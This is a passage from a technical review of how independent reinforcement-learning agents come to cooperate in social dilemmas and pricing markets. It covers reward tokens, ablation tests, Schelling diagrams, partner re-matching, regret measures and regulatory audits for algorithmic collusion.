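The study therefore supports "implicit cooperation" only in the sense of coordination without direct messages. It can't show whether the public indicators helped, because every version includes both the indicators and the group factor. A further experiment could train agents with both, with neither, and with each alone. It would also need to remove the grid-balance payment from the base reward and stop tying the penalty to the grid's imbalance. If the agents still kept the grid balanced, the case for implicit cooperation would be much stronger.

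### Tokens, observers and trust

Some methods connect agents openly. In MATE, which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, agents exchange tokens that count as reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) explains that an agent sends a token to its neighbours if its latest reward is at least as high as its average so far. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward, then replies with a positive token if the sum reaches its own average and a negative one if it doesn't.

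Suppose two agents in the standard matrix have averaged 2 so far, and each token is worth 1. If both cooperate, each gets 3 from the game, 1 from the other's token and 1 from the reply, for a total of 5. If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 4 and sends B a token. B's total is then 1, below its average, so it replies with −1. A ends up with 3, so the tokens have made defecting less rewarding than cooperating.

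With tokens worth 0.2, A would get 3.8 from defecting and 3.4 from cooperating. *MEDIATE* (2024), which develops a successor to MATE, describes having to set the token value in advance as a central limitation. MATE's cooperation is not implicit by the definition used here, because the tokens are messages and make one agent's reward depend on how well another is doing.

Agents can also cooperate by watching one another, without any such transfer. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 independent Q-learners playing the standard matrix. In each round, every agent chose a partner, who could not refuse. Agents based their choice of partner and their move on the last action they had recorded for each agent.

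When agents remembered only what others had done to them, fewer than 20 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation. This share rose above 40 percent when both agents in a pair, not just the one that had chosen its partner, updated their partner preferences after a game. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent observe each game. Mutual cooperation rose above 90 percent, averaged over 20 simulations, and most agents learned tit-for-tat. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation was about 85 percent, but adding a second observer raised it above 90 percent again.

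The observers saw moves but not payoffs, so this is much closer to implicit cooperation than MATE is. However, it requires agents to recognise one another and record moves accurately.

Emergent Trust Learning needs even less information. Its agents don't exchange messages or need to know who the other agents are. Each one keeps a trust value that rises after good outcomes and falls after bad ones, and uses it to decide when to explore. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in a four-floor tower where a platform carries four units of food from top to bottom. The agent on each floor can take up to two units and is rewarded for what it eats, so greedy agents near the top can starve those below. The agents swap floors at random after each round.

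These agents succeeded in more than 90 percent of episodes, while ordinary Q-learners never cooperated reliably. But the success rate was high from the start of training, so the trust rule or its starting values may explain much of their restraint. A second test gives better evidence of learning. The researchers forced all agents to be greedy for 200 episodes, and the success rate then climbed back above 90 percent after about 3,000 episodes.

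The designers still decide which outcomes should raise trust, such as how much food remains. This builds in part of the cooperative behavior, though it doesn't connect the agents' rewards. Chen and colleagues also tested the method in the prisoner's dilemma, but only against fixed strategies, so that test doesn't show whether two trust-based learners would cooperate.

### When a shared reward doesn't produce cooperation

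A shared reward can make cooperation worthwhile without making it easy to learn. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) showed this with two agents that share one key. Each agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both receive another 1 if both doors are opened. An agent that has used the key loses nothing by leaving it for the other. But agents see only the squares around them, and one that finds the key can't tell whether the other has dropped it there. Malenfant and Richards call such help a hidden gift.

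They tested nine learning methods with ten seeds each. In every case, trained agents opened both doors less often than agents moving at random. The failures included methods with critics that use information from all agents and methods that combine the agents' value estimates into a group value. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't solve the problem.

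Adding each agent's own last action to its observations helped agents trained with a plain policy gradient. They opened both doors much more often than random agents, though the results varied widely. Agents trained with the other methods still failed. The successful agents probably needed this record of their own behavior to connect dropping the key with the later reward.

Malenfant and Richards also trained these policy-gradient agents on each part of the reward separately. With only the individual reward, the agents stopped opening both doors. With only the collective reward, they opened both doors much less often than when they had the two rewards together, perhaps because they no longer had an early reward for learning to use the key. So the shared reward was necessary but not sufficient for cooperation in this task.

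### How to close the channels

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what depends on it. For each channel, the table lists an ablation and the result that would count against implicit cooperation.

| Channel | How to close it | Result against implicit cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Group term in the reward | Train each agent only on its own payoff | Payoffs fall to the Nash level |
| Group-wide normalisation | Rescale all rewards by a fixed number | High payoffs disappear with the group statistics |
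| Shared policy or value table | Give agents separate tables and different starting values | Agents no longer learn to cooperate |
| Critic that sees everyone | Restrict each critic to its agent's observations and payoff | Cooperation fails even with longer training |
| Pooled experience | Give each agent its own store and as much experience as before | Agents stop changing together and return to defection |
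| Common random numbers | Give each agent an independent random stream | Cooperation ends when exploratory moves stop matching |
| Messages or tokens | Block messages and remove tokens from the reward | Agents defect without them |
| Selection by group score | Fix the settings in advance and report every run | Only the selected groups cooperate |

Researchers need to retrain the agents after each change. Blocking tokens only at evaluation would test policies that the tokens had already shaped, and agents trained earlier on a group reward would have the same problem. Researchers should also train one version with every channel closed, because one channel may make up for the loss of another.

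Closing a channel can remove a shared signal, but it can also make learning harder, so experiments need a control to tell which caused a fall in cooperation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a useful control for changes to the reward. Its agents have separate policies, critics and reward models, and some receive their own reward rescaled without any information about the others. If these agents improve as much as agents with a social term in their reward, the rescaling is enough to explain the gain.

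Some signals should stay because any real agent would have them. One way to identify them is to imagine that each agent has a different owner and that the owners share no private data. A seller would still see its rivals' posted prices, and a battery operator would see the market price and any data the grid operator publishes. Neither would see a rival's profits, value estimates or random seed.

Removing a public observation can help explain how agents cooperate, but if cooperation then falls, that isn't evidence against implicit cooperation. Leung and colleagues' agents cooperated less than half as often without observers, even though the observers had never supplied anyone's payoff. The energy market's coordination score is a less clear case because it exists only if someone calculates and publishes it. If agents need that score to cooperate, the result applies only to markets that provide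 it.

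## Could the environment explain the result?

Agents with separate rewards, policies and random numbers can still get high payoffs simply because their environment rewards each of them for cooperating. The first thing to check is whether the task is a dilemma. If cooperating is best for each agent whatever the others do, agents that cooperate have only learned to serve their own interests.

### When a task is a dilemma

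Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give four conditions for a two-player social dilemma:

- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
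- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both.

The standard matrix meets all four conditions and has both greed and fear. Game theorists call a game Chicken if it has only greed and a Stag Hunt if it has only fear. Mutual cooperation is a one-shot Nash equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, so agents that reach it have not exceeded the Nash level. When the agents have different payoffs, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the conditions to hold for each agent separately.

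A small change in payoffs can remove the dilemma. In the standard matrix, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. Suppose a designer changes only the cost:

| Cost of cooperating | R | T | P | S | Best action in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Defect |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | Defect |
| −0.1 | 4.1 | 4 | 1 | 1.1 | Cooperate |

A negative cost means that the cooperative act also gives the agent a small reward, for example if it sometimes finds an apple while cleaning a river. The payoff for mutual cooperation differs by only 0.2 between the last two rows, but the one-shot equilibrium switches from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A researcher who still used 1 as the Nash payoff would report full cooperation when each agent was just choosing the action that gave it more reward. This mistake is easy to make in a video game because nobody writes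 down the payoff matrix.

Exploration can also move a game across the boundary. If T falls from 4 to 2.9 and the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Against a partner that defects by accident with probability e, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if 3(1 − e) > 2.9(1 − e) + e, which requires e to be below 1/11. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if an otherwise cooperative partner chooses at random in less than about 18 percent of rounds. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally how exploration shifts the boundaries between games of this kind.

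### Reading a Schelling diagram

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two agents. A Schelling diagram replaces it with two lines. One shows what an agent earns by cooperating and the other shows what it earns by defecting, for each possible number of other cooperators.

Suppose five agents can each contribute 1 to a common pot. The pot triples and the agents share it equally, so each contribution gives each agent 0.6, including the contributor.

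| Other contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff from not contributing | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The line for not contributing is 0.4 higher at every point, so the only one-shot equilibrium is that nobody contributes. Yet all five agents would be better off if everyone contributed, because each would earn 2.0. The diagram also shows the minimum viable coalition size, described by Du and colleagues, which is the number of agents that must cooperate before each cooperator earns more than it would if everyone defected. Here it is two, since two contributors earn 0.2 each. If the pot grew 5.5-fold instead of threefold, each contribution would return 1.1 to the contributor and the dilemma would disappear.

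The payoff lines for contributing and free riding can also cross. If contributing is better when few others contribute and worse when many do, the equilibrium contains some contributors and some free riders. A researcher who assumed that nobody contributes at the Nash equilibrium would mistake these equilibrium contributions for cooperation.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) estimated such diagrams for two five-player video games. Cleanup is a larger version of the river-cleaning game that Meulemans and colleagues used. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The researchers forced some agents to cooperate in Harvest by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they forced some to free-ride by removing their ability to clean,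 and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Both games were dilemmas. A diagram made this way should plot only the agents' own payoffs, because the group reward would make cleaning look better than it is.

The lines also depend on which policies represent cooperation and defection. Leibo and colleagues sorted policies in their apple-gathering game by how often agents fired the beam that removes a rival. Firing earns no reward in itself, so it benefits an agent only if the absent rival would have taken apples that the agent can now collect. Agents fired less when apples were plentiful and when a hit removed the rival only briefly. The learning method was the same throughout, so peaceful behavior when apples were plentiful may show only that agents had little to gain by firing.

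Meeting the dilemma conditions doesn't determine what learners will do either, because the payoff matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn and carry out. Leibo and colleagues estimated prisoner's dilemma matrices for both the gathering game and their hunting game, but they identified a factor that promotes cooperation in one game and discourages it in the other.

### When defecting damages the environment

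In a stochastic game, the agents' actions change the state of the environment, which then changes their payoffs. Such a game can contain a dilemma in every round and still make cooperation the best long-run choice for each agent.

Geng and colleagues analyse a game with a productive state and a degraded one. Cooperating always reduces an agent's own reward by c, but it raises the partner's reward by b_A in the productive state and only b_B in the degraded one. The next round is productive if both agents cooperate and degraded if either defects. The agents see the state but not each other's past moves.

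Suppose the partner always cooperates. An agent that defects once in the productive state saves c now. In the next round its partner's help is worth b_B instead of b_A, and if the agent then cooperates, the environment recovers. Cooperating is therefore better when

δ × (b_A − b_B) > c.

The same condition applies in the degraded state, where defecting delays recovery by a round. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, it holds for any discount factor above 1/3. Two agents that cooperate unconditionally are then in equilibrium, which can't happen in the ordinary repeated dilemma. Neither would retaliate against a defector, but the degraded environment would still reduce the defector's later payoffs. By the definition used here, this isn't implicit cooperation, because the high payoffs don't depend on how the agents respond to each other.

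The state can also act as a memory. Agents that cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one are playing a version of grim trigger, because the degraded state is evidence that someone defected. For this strategy to sustain cooperation, the discount factor only has to exceed c/b_A, which is 1/5 in the example. Removing agents' memory of past moves therefore doesn't prevent punishment if they can still infer past defection from the environment.

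Geng and colleagues simulated Q-learners, each with its own value table and payoffs, using a discount factor of 0.999 and starting values that favoured defection. The learners consistently learned to cooperate in both states, which is the unconditional policy rather than the one that resembles grim trigger. In larger groups, where each defector adds to the risk of degradation, an individual has less influence on the state. With the payoffs used in the study, the researchers' formula allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four. In simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

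Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a harsher environment in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. In the good state, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Any defection moves both agents to a bad state where they earn nothing, and each round they have a 5 percent chance of returning to the good state, whatever they do. Each agent learns from its own payoff with its own policy and critic, so the reward isn't shared.

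They call the game a prisoner's dilemma with environmental feedback, and the good state taken alone is one. The picture changes once the future counts. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted payoffs from the good state are:

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent always cooperates** | 40 | −1.4 |
| **Agent always defects** | 6.9 | 0 |

Once the discount factor exceeds about 0.2, the game is a Stag Hunt, because defecting against a cooperator no longer earns a higher return than cooperating. The agents then have to find the better of two equilibria, which is easier than cooperating despite a constant incentive to defect.

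Exploration affects which equilibrium the agents find. The researchers calculated the average learning path at a discount factor of 0.9, using a term in each agent's objective that rewards varied behavior. When this term was weak, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation. At an intermediate strength all of them did, because exploration weakened strong preferences for defection and the agents then kept the environment in its good state more often. When the term was stronger still, the agents acted too randomly to sustain cooperation. Exploration did not help by correcting wrong value estimates, since these agents' critics already evaluate the current policies accurately.

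### Crowded maps

Some environments affect how well agents perform together even though no agent can gain by defecting. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025), agents on a square grid had to reach a single goal. Yamaguchi varied the grid from 8 to 32 squares a side and filled between 3 and 50 percent of it with agents, using 50 seeds per condition. Success, measured as the share of episodes in which every agent arrived, was high only on small, sparse grids and fell towards zero as the grids became more crowded.

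Each agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.005 per step, so the individual rewards contained no group term. But the agents shared one neural network and one store of experience, and an episode ended once their combined reward reached 80 percent of the number of agents, so they were less independent than the name "independent Q-learning" suggests. The study also didn't show that the task was a dilemma, since an agent that reached the goal quickly wasn't giving up a better payoff to help the others.

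The stopping rule might explain part of the decline. With four agents, an episode can't reach its target of 3.2 until all four arrive. With ten agents, nine arrivals can be enough to reach the target of 8 and end the episode before the tenth agent arrives. If the evaluation used the same rule, larger groups would have been less likely to record a success, for reasons unrelated to coordination.

The study is evidence that crowding can make this kind of learner fail at a navigation task. It doesn't show that crowding makes self-interested agents less cooperative, but researchers could easily mistake a similar drop in performance for defection in an environment that does contain a social dilemma.

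### Who meets whom

The environment also determines which agents meet. Arslan and colleagues tested this in a version of Calvano and colleagues' pricing market. Before the first run, they registered their hypotheses, statistical tests, stopping rule and a frozen copy of the code.

Each run had four sellers trading in 16 two-seller markets for 8,000 rounds. In half of the runs, the same two sellers always met in eight of the markets and the other two always met in the remaining eight. In the other half, all the sellers changed partners at random after every episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average. The researchers also varied whether sellers could see the rival's last price and whether they could send short messages. These three choices gave eight conditions. Each of the five blocks contained one run of every condition, for a total of 40 runs.

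The sellers combined a Q-table with a small language model, but the table always set the price in the frozen policies, so this is mainly an experiment on Q-learning. The messages were almost useless. In a check on one block, the model wrote nearly the same sentence regardless of market conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether communication helps sellers raise prices.

In the main registered comparison, keeping the same partner raised the profit index by 0.27 on average over training. The difference was positive in all 20 matched pairs of runs. In the table below, "post hoc" means that the researchers chose the comparison after seeing data, and "exploratory" marks experiments outside the registered plan. Every row except the last two compares sellers that kept one partner with sellers that changed partners.

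| Comparison | Status | Difference in profit index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions, averaged over training | Registered | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Rival's price hidden, end of training | Post hoc | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Rival's price visible, end of training | Post hoc | 0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Plain Q-learners, four sellers | Exploratory | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.34 |
| Plain Q-learners, two sellers | Exploratory | −0.025 | −0.065 to 0.015 |
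| Plain Q-learners, one permanent partner against full rematching | Exploratory | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Plain Q-learners, about three permanent partners against full rematching | Exploratory | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 |

The hidden-price result is the most revealing. Like Courthoud's sellers that saw only their own last price, these sellers couldn't react to a rival's price cut once their policies were frozen, so they couldn't punish one. Yet sellers with a permanent partner averaged 0.53 over training, compared with 0.23 for those that changed partners. From 80 percent of the starting points tested, a seller with a permanent partner could have gained immediately by cutting its price by four steps, with no response from its rival, so these sellers were neither in equilibrium nor cooperating implicitly.

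The two-seller experiment shows that re-pairing alone doesn't lower prices. With only two sellers, each seller always gets the same partner back, but the episodes still end and the price histories still move around as before. This made no important difference to prices over 25 blocks of plain Q-learners. With four sellers, re-pairing lowered prices in all 25 blocks, so the effect must come from meeting different partners.

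The number of partners may matter more than how long each partnership lasts. The comparison with three permanent partners came from a programming error that drew the initial pairs separately in each market and then fixed them. Each seller therefore had about three permanent partners at once, and prices were close to those under full rematching. With only five blocks, the interval is too wide to show that the two arrangements are equivalent.

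Spontaneous coupling could explain these results because it requires learners to meet repeatedly, but only some of the researchers' predictions based on it held. A simpler possible explanation is that a seller with several rivals learns the best reply to their average behavior, and that reply is more competitive. The experiments don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

Several features of the design limit what the comparison shows:

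- Sellers that kept a partner also gained more experience with that partner and met it in eight markets at once.
- The language model received about six times as many updates when partners stayed together. This can't account for the whole effect, because the plain Q-learners have no language model.
- Hiding the rival's price also made the table smaller and easier to learn, so the hidden and visible conditions differ in more than the chance to punish.
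- With visible prices, the gap between plain Q-learners shrank with longer training, to 0.22 after a million rounds. With hidden prices it was still 0.77.

### Subtracting an ordinary best response

When one seller lowers its price, its rival usually earns more in that round by lowering its own somewhat, so the rival's cut can look like punishment when it is only a sensible reply to current conditions. Near the monopoly price in this market, the best one-round reply to a cut of four price steps is a cut of one step.

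Arslan and colleagues corrected for this in their forced-deviation test. They ran the frozen policies twice from the same starting point, once undisturbed and once with one seller forced to cut its price to four steps below its rival's. They added up how much lower the rival's price was in the second run over 25 rounds. They then subtracted the total amount by which a seller choosing the best one-round reply would have lowered its price in the same situation.

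Suppose the forced seller's price stays low for three rounds, and the best one-round reply is to cut by one step each time. If the rival cuts by four steps each round, its raw response is 12 and its corrected response is 9. If it cuts by only one step each round, these are 3 and 0. A rival that follows the best reply with a delay or some smoothing provably also has a corrected response of zero in the long run.

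The correction lowered the average response from 6.99 to 3.61 among sellers that kept their partner, saw its prices and could not send messages. Among sellers that changed partners, saw prices and could send messages, it lowered the average from 5.16 to −2.04. An uncorrected test would have counted both responses as punishment.

A corrected score of zero doesn't rule out punishment. The table groups prices into four broad ranges, and in 43 percent of the tests with visible prices, the forced cut stayed within the same range. In those tests the rival couldn't detect the cut, but the calculation still subtracted a best reply to it, which made the score negative. Punishment can also lower the corrected score by keeping the deviator's price down for longer, which increases the amount subtracted.

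The registered test of whether permanent partners punish more was inconclusive. The estimated difference was 1.48, with an interval from −1.50 to 4.75, and the researchers had set 4 as the smallest difference that would matter. They had expected only about an even chance of detecting a difference that large. A second version of the test, which allowed for replies to the last five rounds of prices, gave almost the same result. The experiment provides good evidence that permanent partners raise prices in this market, but it does not show whether they also lead sellers to punish more.

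### Testing the environment's role

**Changing the partners** requires at least two comparisons, because replacing a permanent partner with a series of strangers changes both how many partners an agent has and how long each stays. One group could have a single permanent partner, another several permanent partners, and a third several partners that keep changing, with all three groups playing the same number of rounds. A two-agent version with the same resets would show whether the re-pairing procedure itself has an effect. If payoffs depend on the partners but the agents can't respond to one another's actions, as in the hidden-price markets, the result comes from how they learn together.

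A researcher can remove feedback from the state by recording the sequence of states in one set of runs and replaying it in another. The agents then face good and bad conditions as often as before, but their actions no longer cause them. In the two-state game, an agent would now gain 1 in every round by defecting, so agents that see only the state should learn to defect. If they keep cooperating, failed learning or a shared signal becomes a more likely explanation. Agents that also remember their partner's moves could still sustain cooperation by responding to each other.

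Hiding the environment's state from the agents is a separate test of whether they cooperate unconditionally to protect the environment or treat its degradation as a sign of defection. Only the unconditional cooperators can carry on without seeing the state.

Varying the payoffs can distinguish between several explanations at once. Suppose cooperating adds 3 to the partner's payoff and subtracts c from the agent's own, the discount factor is 0.5, and agents choose at random in 10 percent of rounds. The table shows the values of c for which each explanation could work, calculated from the conditions Geng and colleagues derive.

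| What sustains cooperation | Condition | Possible when c is |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating is individually best | c < 0 | Below 0 |
| Pavlov | δ > c / (3 − c) | Below 1 |
| Grim trigger | δ > c / 3 | Below 1.5 |
| Spontaneous coupling | ε < 1 − √(c / 3) | Below 2.43 |

A researcher would train new agents at each cost and find the cost at which cooperation collapses. If cooperation disappears as soon as the cost becomes positive, the environment was enough to explain it. If cooperation survives at a cost of 2, neither Pavlov nor grim trigger can explain it. Changing the discount factor should move the limits for these two strategies but not the limit for coupling. The limits are approximate because the formulas for Pavlov and grim trigger ignore exploration. Agents may also find a stable arrangement hard to learn.

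More complex games have no single cost to vary. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) instead uses the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep if exchanging the rest is to resolve the dilemma. In the standard matrix, an agent that keeps a share s and gives the rest to its partner gains from cooperating when 3(1 − s) > s, so the level is 0.75. At a cost of 0.1, the level rises to 0.97, close to the value of 1 at which the dilemma disappears. The paper estimates the level in complex games by training agents. Environments with levels near 1 are weak tests of cooperation, because sharing a little reward would be enough to produce it.

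Finally, researchers can test agents in altered environments after training. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built versions of Cleanup and Harvest for language models, with a new layout and new hidden rules in each episode. The same approach would work for reinforcement learning agents. Each altered version needs its own Schelling diagram, because changing how apples regrow can remove the dilemma.

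In Harvest, for example, a researcher could make apples regrow at a fixed rate however many the agents pick. Taking every apple would then harm nobody. If trained agents with their policies frozen still leave some behind, they are following a habit from training, and agents retrained in the new version should lose it. A researcher could also keep the original regrowth rule but move the apple patches. If the agents still find apples easily but now strip the patches bare, they had learned how to behave on one map rather than a general rule of restraint.

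## Could the high payoffs come from exploitation?

An agent can also earn more than the Nash payoff at its partner's expense. In the standard matrix, the average payoff is 2 whether two agents take turns defecting or one always defects on an unconditional cooperator. In the second case, the cooperator earns 0, less than the Nash payoff of 1.

### Finding the victim

Researchers can separate these cases by reporting the group's lowest payoff and its Nash welfare alongside the average payoff. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the payoffs, which for two agents is the square root of their product. For a given total, it is highest when both agents earn the same, and it is zero if either earns nothing.

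| What happens | Payoffs | Average | Lowest | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate, but A defects in even rounds | 3.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.29 |
| The agents take turns defecting | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A always defects, B always cooperates | 4, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nash welfare can still be high when one agent exploits the other. In the earlier extortion example, an agent that cooperated 30 percent of the time after its partner cooperated earned 3.7, and its partner earned 0.9. Their Nash welfare is 1.82, well above the 1 for mutual defection, although the partner earned less than its Nash payoff. The safest check is to compare each agent's payoff with its own Nash payoff, which the definition of implicit cooperation already requires.

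Researchers also have to find the lowest payoff within each run before they average across runs. If A exploits B in half of the runs and B exploits A in the other half, each agent averages 2, even though every run has a victim. The payoffs within a run must cover enough rounds, because two agents that take turns getting the higher payoff look like an exploiter and a victim in any single round.

### Caring about others without seeing their rewards

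*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) shows how much these measures can change a ranking. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the model to what the other agents observe and do, to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. The agent's objective includes a social preference based on these estimates. A benevolent agent's objective increases when the others do well, while an inequity-averse agent's decreases when it is ahead of or behind them.

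No agent receives another's reward. But in the main experiments all agents earn rewards for the same events, so an agent that accurately estimates another's reward comes close to having the reward the designers withheld. The designers also built in concern for the others, as Morri and colleagues did, so the results provide little evidence about purely self-interested learners.

The researchers compared several versions in Clean Up, their version of the river-cleaning game, with five agents and eight seeds:

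| Agents | Apples eaten by the group | Lowest agent's apples | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent, given the others' true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent, using their own estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity-averse, using their own estimates | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

The group with the most apples had split into eaters and cleaners. Its two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. In the inequity-averse group, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples. These agents also used their own value estimates to predict what the others would earn next. Without these predictions, the others treated an agent that had just cleaned the river as badly off, although apples were about to grow for it, and they ate less in response.

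But high Nash welfare doesn't prove that agents care about each other. In the study's version of Harvest, the highest Nash welfare came from a control group whose agents ignored each other's outcomes.

In a third game, Escape Room, the best total requires some agents to lose reward in each episode. A door opens only if at least three of the five agents pull a lever in the same step. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and each agent standing at the door when it opens gains 10. Nobody pulls the lever in the one-shot equilibrium, so the Nash payoff is 0. The most successful groups reached the best possible total of 17, an average of 3.4 per agent. But in every run, the same two agents collected 10 in each episode and the other three lost 1, which is not implicit cooperation by the definition used here.

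The researchers then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes, so that an agent that had been ahead valued its own gains less. In the inequity-averse group of five, this spread the burden in all eight runs. The lowest agent now gained 1.27 on average, but the group's total fell to about 13 because the agents coordinated poorly. In one set of runs, each agent pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents chose independently at that rate, exactly three would pull it 18 percent of the time, which is what the researchers observed.

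### What regret measures

An agent can also exploit the way its partner learns. Extortion is one example, which can turn into cooperation when both agents try it. Other examples involve learners that guarantee low regret, a measure of how much better an agent could have done with a single fixed action. Over n rounds, with the agent choosing aₜ and its partner choosing bₜ, the regret per round is

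regret = (1/n) × [ maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ) ]

where u is the agent's payoff and the maximum is over its fixed actions. In the standard matrix, where defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating against the same move, an agent's regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates:

| Pair | Payoffs | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Two grim triggers that keep cooperating | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
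| Two agents that take turns defecting | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A defector and an unconditional cooperator | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Two agents that always defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Regret holds the partner's moves fixed, so it ignores how the partner would have responded to a defection. A patient agent gains nothing by defecting against a grim-trigger partner, so its best-response gain is zero, but its regret is as high as an unconditional cooperator's. A regret audit would flag all sustained cooperation in this game, whether it came from punishment, failed learning or a hidden signal. When one agent exploits another, the audit would flag the victim rather than the exploiter.

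A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round falls towards zero whatever the partner does. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a bound for exponential weights, a method that makes actions more likely the better they would have done so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round over n rounds is at most 2h × √(ln k / n). For the standard matrix and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.07, so the learner can cooperate in at most 7 percent of rounds on average. It is also nearly safe from exploitation, because its average payoff is at most 0.07 below what it would have earned by always defecting.

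### High prices against a no-regret learner

Pricing is different because no single price is best against every rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where two sellers have no costs, can charge up to 1, and compete for one buyer who picks the cheaper seller. If the allowed prices are spaced closely enough, the Nash price is close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, so it never reacts to its rival.

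Suppose the second seller's prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner sells at price p with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) per round on average. The no-regret guarantee pushes it towards the best price, 0.5, where it averages 0.25 per round. The second seller makes the sale in the half of rounds when its price is lower. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it averages 0.125 over all rounds. The buyer pays 0.375 per round on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

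The second seller can do better than this. In numerical tests, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that when it uses its best fixed price distribution, each seller earns about 0.37, so the buyer pays about 0.74. Under one such distribution, the second seller's price exceeds any price p above 0.37 with probability 0.37/p. The learner then earns 0.37 at every such price, and a tiny adjustment makes it prefer the highest. This lets the second seller win most of the sales at lower prices.

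Neither seller is exploited. Both gain, and with evenly spread prices the learner earns twice as much as its rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that the second seller is therefore implicitly cooperating with the learner. But this doesn't fit the definition used here, which requires the agents to respond to each other. Only the learner responds, while the second seller keeps prices high by sticking to its price distribution.

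The same trick would fail in the standard matrix, where a no-regret learner ends up defecting whatever its partner does. The trick also needs one seller that isn't a typical no-regret learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in this market fall to the competitive level if both sellers use algorithms that follow whichever price has the best record so far, as most of the common no-regret algorithms do.

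### Auditing a seller for regret

A seller with little regret is already responding well to its market, so regulators could use regret to test for collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes such an audit. It uses calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, which is stricter than ordinary regret. Ordinary regret compares an agent with one fixed action, while calibrated regret allows a separate replacement for each action, such as charging 7 whenever the seller had charged 8.

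The difference between ordinary and calibrated regret can be large. Suppose two sellers with no costs always charge the same price and split the sales. They charge 1 in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter, 4 in an eighth and 8 in an eighth, so each earns 1.25 per round. No fixed price would have earned a seller more than 1. A price just under 8, for example, makes a sale in only one round in eight. Neither seller has any ordinary regret, but both have high calibrated regret, because each could have nearly doubled its income by charging slightly less than it did in every round.

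Sellers can pass a test of ordinary regret while charging high prices, even without a common timetable. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market where one seller manipulates a rival that uses a common type of no-regret algorithm. Both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than in any equilibrium of a single round, yet each seller's ordinary regret falls to zero. This can't happen if both sellers' calibrated regret falls to zero. The seller with the fixed price distribution would also fail the stricter test of calibrated regret, because when the learner charges almost 1, that seller earns 0.37 but could have earned almost 1 by charging slightly less than the learner.

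The auditor needs a record of each price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price. The refined audit then has four steps:

1. Estimate what each price would have sold. If the algorithm charged a price with probability 0.1 and sold 0.6 units, the auditor records 6 for that price, and 0 in rounds when the algorithm drew a different one. On average this gives the right answer, 0.6.
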